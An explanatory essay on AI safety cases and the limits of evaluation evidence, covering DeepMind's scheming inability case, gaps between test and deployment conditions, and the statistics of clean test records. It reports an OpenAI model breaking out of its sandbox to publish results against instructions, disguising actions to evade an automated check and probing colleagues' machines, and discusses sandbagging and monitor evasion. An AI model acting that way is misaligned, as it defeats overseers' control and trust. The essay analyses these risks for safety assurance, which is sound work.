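# When past evaluations can support a safety case in new conditions

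## What a safety case is and where evaluations enter it

A safety case is an argument, set out step by step and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. For decades, engineers have written them for nuclear plants, aircraft and other dangerous systems. Since 2024, researchers and a few developers have been trying to write them for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available.

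Much of the evidence in these newer cases comes from evaluations, which are tests in which someone gives a model a set of tasks and records what it does. An evaluation covers particular tasks and a particular version of the model at one time, but the decision that rests on it concerns what happens afterwards, perhaps with longer tasks, different users or a newer model. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write that how far such results generalise is still an open problem, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post for the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. They also concede that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system.

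### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives (what must be true for the system to count as safe enough), arguments, evidence and scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). A safety case must explain why the risk is acceptable. A test report or a checklist doesn't do this, even if it shows that the developer ran the best available tests and followed every best practice. The burden of proof is on the writer, and the system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. Usually the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides whether to accept it.

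The argument is a tree of claims, with the conclusion that the decision-maker cares about at the top. In an illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, that conclusion is that the system has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. No test can check this directly, so the writer breaks it into smaller and smaller claims until each claim at the bottom is specific enough for a piece of evidence to settle it.

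*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through the process for cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and splits that claim by "risk model", a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. In one risk model, the AI helps a technically literate non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, about as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Evaluators won't test this on a real power grid, so the template uses proxy tasks, which stand in for the real capability of concern. These are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The template then adds the details of the test setup, and ends with a claim that evaluators can check against test scores, such as that the model did no better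 than the apprentice baseline on a suite of vulnerability-discovery tasks.

The argument gets from its main claim down to the evidence mostly through two kinds of inference. Decomposition splits a claim into parts that together cover it. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, and problems with evaluations tend to arise here. The writer wants to establish that the model is bad at finding vulnerabilities, but the evidence establishes only that it failed a particular test suite under particular conditions. That failure supports the broader claim only if the suite and the conditions resemble real-world vulnerability finding closely enough. Goemans and colleagues attach this assumption to the argument as a separate claim that needs its own support.

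An assumption of this kind is a linking premise, which lets a result from the tested conditions support a claim about the conditions of interest. Linking premises are easy to leave out because the result and the claim can sound alike. For example, a reader can go from "the model did not find our vulnerabilities" to "the model cannot find vulnerabilities" without noticing the difference.

The remaining part is the defeater, a specific reason why a claim or an inference in the case may be false. A scoring error by the testers would defeat the claim about the score. If the scores are right but real targets look nothing like the exercises, that difference defeats the linking premise but not the claim about the score. It is good practice to list the defeaters in the case and either answer each one or say why the remaining doubt is tolerable.

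### From nuclear plants to language models

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant following rules about product design. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow all the rules without examining whether its system as a whole was safe. The safety case developed as the alternative, and defence, aerospace, healthcare and car manufacturing later adopted it. The UK Ministry of Defence's standard calls for an argument that is "compelling, comprehensible, and valid".

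Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners believe safety cases work, but that there is little empirical evidence either way because accidents are too rare to test this well. They also report a long-standing criticism that an adequate case is very hard to write and review, so the document can give people unjustified confidence.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues brought the idea to frontier AI in March 2024 with *Safety Cases*, in which they asked how a developer could justify the claim that its systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made safety cases a research programme the same year. Its *Safety cases at AISI* pointed to early interest from two companies. Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its sketch of the rules for its more dangerous future models, and one of Google DeepMind's levels of protection included a safety case checked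 by a red team (a group whose job is to attack the system or the argument). AISI's *Safety Cases* page lists partial arguments that followed: the cyber template in December 2024, then sketches on containing untrusted models, alignment through debate, and safeguards against misuse, the last in June 2025.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from traditional safety engineering, point out that a conventional safety case follows a system through its whole life, from the first design decisions to decommissioning. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering choices made throughout its life, and the tests before release are one step among many. AI safety cases mostly leave out the earlier stages and begin once the model exists. The developer looks for dangerous behaviour, fails to find it, and argues from that result that the model is safe.

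Part of this difference comes from the technology. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts AI with the deterministic systems, built to a specification, for which engineers first devised safety cases. With no specification to check a model against, its developers have to find out much of what it can do by testing it. But Feakins and colleagues reasonably reply that developers also make training choices that affect safety, such as limiting a model's abilities with chemical or biological weapons, and that a case could draw on those choices. As long as AI safety cases leave that evidence out, they have to rely more heavily on evaluations than aviation cases do, because aviation cases also draw on the rest of the engineers' work.

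### Four kinds of argument, and the one that rests on tests

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could use into four kinds:

- An *inability* argument claims that the system lacks a capability that the harm requires.
- A *control* argument claims that the system could not cause the harm given the restrictions and monitoring around it, even if it could do so without them.
- A *trustworthiness* argument claims that the system could cause the harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
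- A *deference* argument relies on AI advisers, whose credibility the developer must establish beforehand, to judge that the system is safe.

All of these arguments use test results somewhere. A control argument needs tests of whether a model can get round the controls, but it can also rest on a physical or software barrier that an engineer can inspect. An inability argument, by contrast, is that a model lacks a capability, and the usual way to support it is to search hard for the capability and report not finding it.

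The difficulty is lopsided. To prove that a model *has* a dangerous capability, one convincing demonstration is enough. To argue that it lacks one, according to Clymer and colleagues, a developer has to support a whole set of claims:

- The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out the harmful strategies the team has identified.
- The model fails those tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training aimed at getting it to succeed.
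- Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
- The model will go on failing throughout the deployment, even as it learns or as people modify it.
- The red team is good enough at thinking up harmful strategies to keep pace with real attackers and with the AI itself.

The failure after fine-tuning is the only test result on the list. The other items concern how to interpret that failure, and repeating the test does not help with that.

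The field nevertheless began with inability arguments. Goemans and colleagues call inability the simplest and best understood argument, and observed in 2024 that developers were largely relying on it, explicitly or implicitly. The AI Security Institute judged that year that existing models were too weak to pose the most severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so arguments from capability tests were sufficient. That judgement was about the models of 2024 and would not hold as models became more capable. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as strong for weak systems but poor at scaling, because an AI able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some capabilities that anyone would consider dangerous.

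### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability case about scheming, which is the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. The case is meant to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming, even if it were inclined to. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined the argument node by node in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a deployment or meant it as research, but they found it unusually explicit about its structure, which makes it a good example.

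Two abilities matter in it. Stealth is the ability to act without one's overseers noticing, and the case sets the bar at the level of the most skilled humans. Situational awareness is, roughly, a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge and to seek out more. In outline, the tree looks like this:

- *Top-level claim:* the model, in the given deployment, could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.
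  - *What severe harm requires:* a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
    - Stealth, because ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm, all but the most skilled of them.
    - Situational awareness, because (according to DeepMind) there is expert consensus that it is necessary.
  - *What the model lacks:* it does not have top human-level stealth, or it does not have sufficient situational awareness.
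    - On stealth, the proxy tasks reflect the ability that real scheming requires, and the model does worse on them than humans.
    - On situational awareness, a model that fails the proxy tasks lacks the basic ability, and this model fails them.

The argument is logically valid. The upper branch is the claim that severe harm through scheming requires both stealth at the required level and the required awareness. The lower branch is the claim that the model lacks at least one of these. If both claims are true, the model will not cause severe harm through scheming.

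The conclusion holds if the model lacks either stealth or awareness, so it can survive an error about one of them. How much protection this gives depends on whether the two errors tend to occur together. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that the tests are wrong about stealth and a 10% chance that they are wrong about awareness. If the errors are independent, the chance that the model has both abilities is 1%. If whatever caused one error also caused the other, the chance is close to 10%, and the second set of tests adds almost no assurance.

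The two sets of results are hard to defend as independent. Barrett and colleagues raise the same defeater against both, one that DeepMind's authors had already raised: the model may have done badly because of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test) or evaluation awareness (recognising that it is being tested). Either could depress both sets of scores. The guidance that the reviewers work from also discourages either-or arguments, because a writer often needs both halves to reach adequate confidence. Redundancy in the lower branch does not help if the upper branch is wrong to claim that severe harm requires both abilities, and the reviewers dispute that claim too.

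DeepMind explicitly states two of the steps from test results to deployment as claims in the argument tree. The first claim is that the stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming would require. In one of these tasks, the model must spot an opportunity for subversion, carry it out, and then alter or delete the traces. In another, it must get prohibited content past an automated monitor by careful phrasing. The second claim is that a model that fails the situational-awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness. In most of those tasks, the model works as an agent on a Linux computer and can finish the job only if it notices that a configuration file is blocking it and edits the file.

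The case also extends the test results in two less obvious ways. First, the tests mainly examined the model by itself, whereas employees would use it inside a larger software system with memory, tools, permissions and monitors. Barrett and colleagues drew up a plausible version of that system with eleven components, of which the tests had covered one, the language model at the core. DeepMind's paper doesn't describe the deployed system, so anyone who relies on the case has to assume that the other ten components make no difference. Second, DeepMind extends the conclusion to "immediate successors" within four months, assuming that the next versions will not acquire the missing abilities even as the company works to make its models more capable.

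By contrast, no test result supports the premise about human employees. DeepMind argues for it by analogy, applying a judgement about people under oversight to machines under oversight.

### Three questions about any test result

Barrett and colleagues separately assess DeepMind's evidence for performance on the tests, the validity of the tests as proxies, and transfer to deployment. They find the weakest support for the claims about deployment. The same separation works for any safety case that relies on evaluations.

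Judging how much an evaluation's results show about the conditions it was run in is mostly a matter of statistics. A model that fails a stealth task in every trial might still succeed once in a few hundred attempts. How firmly the results rule that out depends on how many trials the testers ran and how they chose them.

A test score alone doesn't show whether the test measured the right thing. A model can fail to edit a configuration file because it is unaware of its situation, uses the tools poorly, gives up early, or chooses to fail. The score is the same in each case, but only some of these explanations support the safety case's claim.

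An evaluation result may not carry over to new conditions. Even a valid measurement of what the model could do by itself in one session does not show what it could do with working credentials and a memory that lasts for weeks.

These are worth keeping separate because work on one rarely helps with the others. Running ten times as many trials of the same stealth tasks would estimate the model's success rate on those tasks more precisely, but would provide no evidence about whether the tasks measure stealth, or whether the agent that employees use behaves like the bare model that the testers examined.

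## Stating the claim and listing what differs from the tests

Whether a test result carries over to new conditions depends on what those conditions are, so a safety case has to specify them first.

Suppose a developer has tested a new model with 520 adversarial prompts (requests written to draw out harmful answers). It also gave the model 40 tasks to carry out as an agent, with the model running commands and editing files by itself for up to two hours per task in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). None of these tests produced a harmful result. The developer now wants its staff to use the model as an agent that works for days at a time with internet access, and drafts the claim that "the model is safe for internal use".

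### Writing a claim that someone can check

*Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide from the UK safety consultancy Adelard, defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. One of its sample claims covers a system's safety only during the shutdown phase. A safety case is likewise limited to a particular use in a particular environment. The invented draft describes the use and environment only as "internal use" and does not define what would count as unsafe.

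The writer can start the claim by describing the system. A model's name is not enough, because the same model can do very different things with different tools and permissions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write its product software. The assured system includes the model as RobotCorp has configured it, the software that runs it as an agent, its permissions, the checks on its code, and changes to the robots that limit the damage from bad code. It excludes the internet and the model as Google supplies it, although the safety case relies on both.

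The users and the setting may also differ from those in the tests. RobotCorp first planned general use throughout the company. The team had hoped to build on DeepMind's scheming case but found objections to it that they could not answer, so they narrowed their claim to a coding agent for the product-development team. With a narrower claim, the writer has fewer people, tasks and permissions to account for, but the company has to stop anyone else from using the agent.

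The writer also has to define the harm. The cyber template's claim is that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) suggest the alternative claim that the probability of cyber misuse causing more than a stated amount of damage or number of deaths is below a stated percentage.

That percentage is different from the reader's confidence in the claim. The same paper gives the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and whose sunny forecasts are wrong one time in 20. The prediction is that the day will be sunny, and the 95% is how far to trust the forecaster. A developer can therefore choose between a strong claim with weak support and a more modest claim with better support.

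RobotCorp's usual safety requirements limit the financial harm from faults in the agent's code to $10 million, and the safety team aimed for a probability of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months. Those numbers make the claim checkable, but they don't show that the target is right. Nobody derived the 1-in-10,000 figure from anything, which Barrett and colleagues list as an open defeater.

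The last items are the amount of use and the period that the claim covers. RobotCorp's claim holds for three months, and a move from Gemini 2.5 to a hypothetical Gemini 2.6 would suspend the agent's right to add code to the product until the team had revalidated it. (Choosing an expiry date is a separate problem.) With all of these settled, the invented developer could replace its draft with this:

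> Version 1.0 of the model runs in our agent software with a command line, live internet access, notes that persist between sessions, and an automated monitor. If up to 200 of our engineers give it no more than 2,000 tasks, each lasting up to five days, during the three months after release, there is less than a 1% chance that it takes an unauthorised action that costs anyone more than $1 million.

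The number of tasks matters because the risk accumulates. If every task carries the same small probability *p* of such an action, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one over *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. To keep that chance below 1% over 2,000 tasks, *p* has to be below about 1 in 200,000. If the engineers ran 20,000 tasks at that same rate, the chance over the three months would be nearly 10%, with no change to the model. If a claim gives only the rate per task or only the total risk for the period, readers can't calculate the other without the number of tasks.

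Some writers compare systems instead of setting numerical targets. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives the example of a claim that a system is at least as safe as the previous version on relevant misuse benchmarks and consistency metrics. Such a claim is easier to check than an absolute one, but it helps only if the previous version was acceptably safe and people will use the new one in much the same way. The hypothetical developer has no earlier agent that worked for days, so it has no suitable system for comparison.

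### How DeepMind's claim left its conditions open

The top-level claim in DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, is about "AI model X in deployment Y", but the published paper never fully describes the model or the deployment. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the scope of the case in April 2026 and found gaps in almost every part of it.

The case is meant to rule out "severe harm", which the paper doesn't define. In a separate 2025 paper on its approach to safety, DeepMind described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and wrote that society should decide the threshold. The reviewers replied that, without a consensus in society, the developer has to state the scale of harm its own case covers. They needed a definition to continue, so they used New York's RAISE Act and a UK government risk scale to define severe harm as a single incident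 that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

The reviewers also could not tell whether the assured system was the model's weights, the model with its agent software, or everything around it, including the people who oversee it. The paper didn't state how much autonomy the system would have, what tools it could use, how many copies would run, or what would happen when DeepMind updated the model.

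The deployment was "internal", which could mean Google DeepMind or the whole of Google. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android, Chrome and Gmail. If the claim covers all of Google, the agent might work on software that billions of people use, and it could do damage in many more ways. The reviewers also needed to know which teams would use the model, for what purposes, and who would oversee them.

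DeepMind limited its claim to four months but did not tie that limit to anything measurable. The reviewers noted that situational awareness and much of stealth, such as planning and creativity, also make a product more useful, so DeepMind was likely to be strengthening them during those months. They wanted an argument for which observed behaviour would show that the case no longer held.

The top-level claim is also broader than most of the paper, which is about severe harm through scheming. The claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model. The reviewers understood this breadth to be deliberate, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. They still could not tell whether the case covered a person misusing a scheming model, or an honest mistake by the model. Mistakes can do great damage without any concealment. In 2024 a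 faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers.

Each of these gaps prevents reviewers from checking some difference between the tests and the deployment. If nobody has written down which tools the deployed agent has, a reviewer can't point out that the tests used different tools, and the case can look complete when it isn't.

RobotCorp's team had this problem when they tried to reuse DeepMind's case. The reviewers' threshold of $1 billion was a hundred times RobotCorp's limit, so even a sound case would have allowed losses that RobotCorp could not accept. DeepMind had also assumed that it would oversee the model itself, but Barrett and colleagues point out that a customer who buys the model does not get that oversight.

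### Comparing the tests with the intended use

Once the claim is specific, the writer can compare the conditions it covers with those of the tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it was very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the tests. The comparison turns that general worry into a list of specific gaps to work on.

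The table below does this for the invented example. "Tested" means the developer has run tests under the intended condition. "Argued for" means the developer has given a reason why the difference doesn't matter. That reason is a linking premise that others can examine. "Unaddressed" means the case contains neither a test nor a reason.

| Dimension | In the tests | In the intended use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
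| Model version | Version 1.0 | Version 1.0, with no updates for three months | Tested |
| Tools | Command line and files in a sandbox | The same, plus live internet access and engineers' login details | Unaddressed |
| Memory | Erased after every task | Notes that persist between sessions | Unaddressed |
| Task length | Up to two hours | Up to five days | Argued for: a long task is a series of short ones |
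| Ordinary inputs | 40 tasks written by the test team | Whatever work the engineers choose | Argued for: the test team copied common engineering jobs |
| Number of runs | 40 agent tasks, run once each | Up to 2,000 agent tasks | Unaddressed |
| Hostile users | 520 adversarial prompts, answered in text | An engineer who asks the agent to do harm | Tested for text answers; unaddressed for actions |
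| Hostile outsiders | None | Strangers who plant instructions on web pages | Unaddressed |
| Other agents | One agent alone | Up to 20 agents sharing the same code | Unaddressed |
| Human oversight | Testers read every log afterwards | An engineer checks the finished work; a monitor can halt the agent | Argued for: the monitor will catch serious problems |

The row on hostile users shows why a single word is sometimes not enough. The 520 prompts tested hostile requests on a model that could only answer in text, while the 40 agent tasks tested ordinary requests on a model that could act. The developer never tested hostile requests on a model that could act. Comparing conditions one row at a time can easily miss a combination like this, so after filling in the rows, the writer should look for pairs of conditions that occur together in use but not in the tests.

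Tools and memory can change what the agent can do as well as what it can reach. Barrett and colleagues' review of DeepMind's case describes how a model's surroundings can make up for abilities it lacks on its own. A model that is poor at working out where it is running may find that information in a prompt or a stored note. If it is poor at hiding a plan, agent software can string together steps that each look harmless. DeepMind's situational-awareness tests mostly covered single sessions, so they would not detect knowledge that builds up over many sessions. Neither would the invented tests, which erase the model's memory after every task.

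Of the conditions that match the tests, the model version is the one that can most easily stop matching. Developers often update frontier models between major releases, and unless those changes are strictly controlled, a result for one version may not hold for the next. The hypothetical developer can mark this row "tested" only because it has promised not to change the model for three months. If it changes the model in week five to fix a fault, the mark no longer applies.

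Running several agents together adds a risk that a test of a single agent can't show. Each copy may have only the permissions it needs, but the reviewers point out that many copies together could have something close to an administrator's access to the whole network. If the copies can communicate, even through shared files, they could coordinate actions that none could carry out alone. Measurement also gets harder. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each time an evaluation widens, from a model to a system to several agents, the result has more sources of variation.

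For human oversight, the reviewers distinguish the person who sets the task, the person who reviews the output, and the person with the authority to stop the system. A developer should record who does each job in the tests and in the intended use, and how quickly they can act. In the invented tests, somebody read all 40 logs in full. An engineer who gets back five days of work is unlikely to read every command that led to it, so the monitor has to catch problems the engineer misses. The developer's argument therefore depends on a monitor that none of the 40 tasks tested.

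### What OpenAI's tests missed in a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides the best evidence against the premise that a long task is a series of short ones. Published on 20 July, it describes failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The premise sounds reasonable, and a developer could easily leave it unexamined.

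OpenAI had designed the general-purpose model to work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. When OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured.

The main difference was persistence. When OpenAI's earlier models met a restriction in their computing environment, they stopped and went back to the user. This model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox. An evaluation built for a model that gives up early is unlikely to show what a model does after an hour of failed attempts.

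In one incident, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only to an internal channel, but the competition's rules required entrants to submit them to a public website. The model followed the competition's rules. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then published its results. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but could not undo the disclosure, because other competitors had already seen the method and went on to use it.

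This incident happened during an internal evaluation, in a competition that tested research skill rather than safety. A developer can therefore find safety failures by reading the logs of tests it ran for other reasons. The incident also involved several rows of the comparison, because the task was long, the model had read conflicting instructions from an outside source, and the sandbox had a weakness that less persistent models had not found.

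In another incident, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved in private submissions, and it tried to obtain their solutions. When an automated check blocked the attempt, the model disguised its actions so that the check would not recognise them. It disclosed this in both its comments to the user and its recorded reasoning. The check looked at actions individually, and OpenAI concluded that steps that each look acceptable can together lead to an outcome that nobody would approve.

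OpenAI paused internal access and worked on the model and its safeguards. It turned the failures it had seen into new adversarial evaluations meant to match the length and mix of real work. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained this one to remember them better. That finding undermines the invented developer's premise about task length. A model that follows an instruction throughout a two-hour test may lose track of it by the third day of a long run, and no series of separate two-hour tests would show this.

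The company also built a monitor that follows a whole session rather than one action at a time. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Users got better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

To test the new monitoring, OpenAI reran the model with the new safeguards in a small set of the internal environments where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

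OpenAI's account is good evidence that a set of evaluations can miss serious behaviour when tasks get longer, since the company had little reason to invent failures. It is weaker evidence that the repairs worked, because OpenAI published no counts or rates for the replays, which covered only situations where it already knew something had gone wrong. It also warned that the model would not necessarily try the same thing twice, so a replay without the bad behaviour might mean only that the model had taken a different route. OpenAI does report that improvement on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in actual use. A safety case needs this kind of link between tests and deployment, but OpenAI gives no figures for it.

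"Low severity" was also OpenAI's own judgement. One action the safeguards missed was exploring other machines on the company's network for no good reason, including failed attempts to get into some that belonged to other employees. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the harm threshold, and a developer who sets the threshold only after seeing the results can set it just above whatever happened.

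## Calculating how much a clean test record shows

Suppose the invented developer could close every gap in its comparison, so that its 40 agent tasks were a random sample of the work its engineers will give the agent. It would still have only 40 clean runs as evidence about up to 2,000 future tasks. It could then calculate how much those runs show about the future tasks.

Tests almost never match real use this closely. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, still recommends doing the arithmetic under this generous assumption first. This makes sense because if the evidence can't support a claim even when all of it is assumed to be relevant, the claim is too optimistic and there is no need to argue about relevance.

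### What zero failures can rule out

Assume again that every trial has the same probability *p* of a harmful result and that the trials are independent, so the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher *p* is, the luckier a system has to be to get through. By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, and treat anything higher as ruled out:

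(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This upper bound is 0.57% (about one in 174) for the 520 clean prompts and 7.2% (about one in 14) for the 40 clean agent tasks.

The bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. This shortcut is called the "rule of three". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero, and recommended it for samples larger than 30. For the 40 agent tasks it gives 7.5%, slightly above the exact figure.

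The 95% confidence attached to such a bound means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound. To get that probability, a reader has to start with a view of how likely the different rates were before the tests, then update it with the test results.

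The bound is also an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the invented agent might never fail. But the 40 tasks are compatible with a rate of 7%, which would mean about 140 harmful actions over 2,000 tasks, and the developer's claim requires a rate below about 1 in 200,000. To bring the bound that low, the developer would need about 600,000 clean tasks, which would take more than 8,000 years of running time if each ran for the full five days. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take about eight years, much longer than the three months the claim lasts.

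### Unsafe systems that pass

Suppose an unsafe agent does something harmful once in every 1,000 tasks. Its chance of getting through all 40 tests is 0.999^40, or about 96%. Its chance of at least one harmful action is about 63% over 1,000 uses and about 86% over the planned 2,000. So an agent that will probably do harm within three months would nearly always pass the tests.

A false certification occurs when a system with an unacceptable true failure rate shows no failures in testing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often this would happen with test suites of different sizes. The figures below are the chance that a model with a given true rate of harmful answers gives none during the test.

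| True rate of harm | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely cited public set of adversarial prompts, contains 520, the same number the invented developer ran. A test of that size will almost certainly catch a model that gives a harmful answer once in 100 prompts, but it has about a 95% chance of missing one that does so once in 10,000.

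Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from a security company's research lab, and she describes the mathematics as elementary. That matters little for the table, which anyone can check with a calculator. The weak point is that she assumes the harm rates. Nobody has good measurements of how often a frontier model would give real help with, say, a biological weapon, so nobody knows which row of the table that harm belongs in, and Kaur is careful not to assign it to one.

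### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

False certification tells a reader how often an unsafe model would pass. To judge what a pass means, the reader also has to know how often a *safe* model would pass, because a result that both would produce equally often is no evidence either way. The likelihood ratio combines the two. It is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. For a clean record over *n* trials it is

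[(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*

where *p*ᵤ is the failure rate of an unsafe system and *p*ₛ that of a safe one. Multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds.

Kaur sets the safe rate at half the unsafe one, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000 and the safe rate is 1 in 2,000, a clean run on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. Someone who started at 50% that the model was unsafe should end at about 44%. With rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the ratio is 0.07, and that person should end at about 7%. A clean run on the 40 invented agent tasks is much weaker evidence. With rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, its ratio is 0.98, which moves the reader from 50% to 49.5%.

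These numbers depend on the failure rate assumed for a safe model. If a safe model never failed and an unsafe one failed on 1 in 1,000 prompts, the ratio for 520 prompts would be 0.59 instead of 0.77. A developer should write down both failure rates before running the test, so that it can't later choose the pair that makes the result look best.

Turning the formula round gives the number of trials needed to push the ratio down to some target τ:

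*n* ≈ −ln τ / (*p*ᵤ − *p*ₛ)

Kaur's table lists how many clean, independent trials different standards require, again with the safe rate set at half the unsafe rate. The row on false certification uses only the unsafe rate.

| What the clean result has to do | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
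| Keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The stakes determine which row applies. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, the developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 in 100. If the developer starts from even odds, the bottom row applies.

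Benchmarks can provide useful evidence about common harms. At a rate of 1 in 100, a clean run on 520 prompts cuts the odds more than tenfold, which Kaur considers a stronger claim than any in developers' current published reports. Of the eight public test suites she examined, seven have the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5%. Kaur is arguing partly against critics who conclude that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and I think her calculations support her on this point.

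Rare harms require far more test prompts than the suites Kaur examined contain. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 100,000, keeping the chance of false certification below 5% takes about 300,000 prompts, and the largest of those suites has 2,100. She describes the shortfall as three orders of magnitude. That is about right for a suite the size of AdvBench, which is nearly 600 times too small, but the largest suite falls short by a factor of about 140. She also assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials. Under that limit, a clean record cannot even halve the odds that the system is unsafe once the unsafe rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000.

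Kaur also concludes, more surprisingly, that when harm is common, a clean record is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. At a rate of 1 in 100 with 520 prompts, she calculates that it provides 1.4 times as much evidence. A model with that rate should give about five harmful answers in 520, so seeing only one suggests that the true rate is lower. Both results are therefore evidence of safety, and the clean record is stronger evidence. Kaur mentions this reversal, but a reader could still wrongly conclude that a clean record cancels out a failure. A failure that testers can reproduce still proves that the model can produce the harmful output.

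Comparing the harm rates of two models takes more data than putting a bound on the rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23%. A test suite that is more than large enough to support a bound of 1% can therefore be too small to show that a new model is safer than the last one.

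When trials are scarce, evaluators can count something that happens more often. If scorers flag borderline answers as well as harmful ones, the measured rate rises, so fewer trials are needed. The hypothetical developer could count every attempt to leave the sandbox, not only actions that would cost $1 million. The safety case would then need an argument connecting those attempts to the costly actions. Skilled attackers can also provide more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts, if they succeed much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones.

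### What counts as one trial

All of these formulas depend on *n*, which is easy to inflate. Suppose the 40 invented agent tasks involved 8,000 separate commands, none of them harmful. Zero failures in 8,000 gives a bound of about 0.04%, nearly 200 times tighter than the bound from 40 tasks. But the developer's claim is about tasks, and the commands within a task are far from independent, since each one follows from the last. If the agent never formed a harmful plan during a task, its 200 harmless commands are mostly repeated evidence of that one fact.

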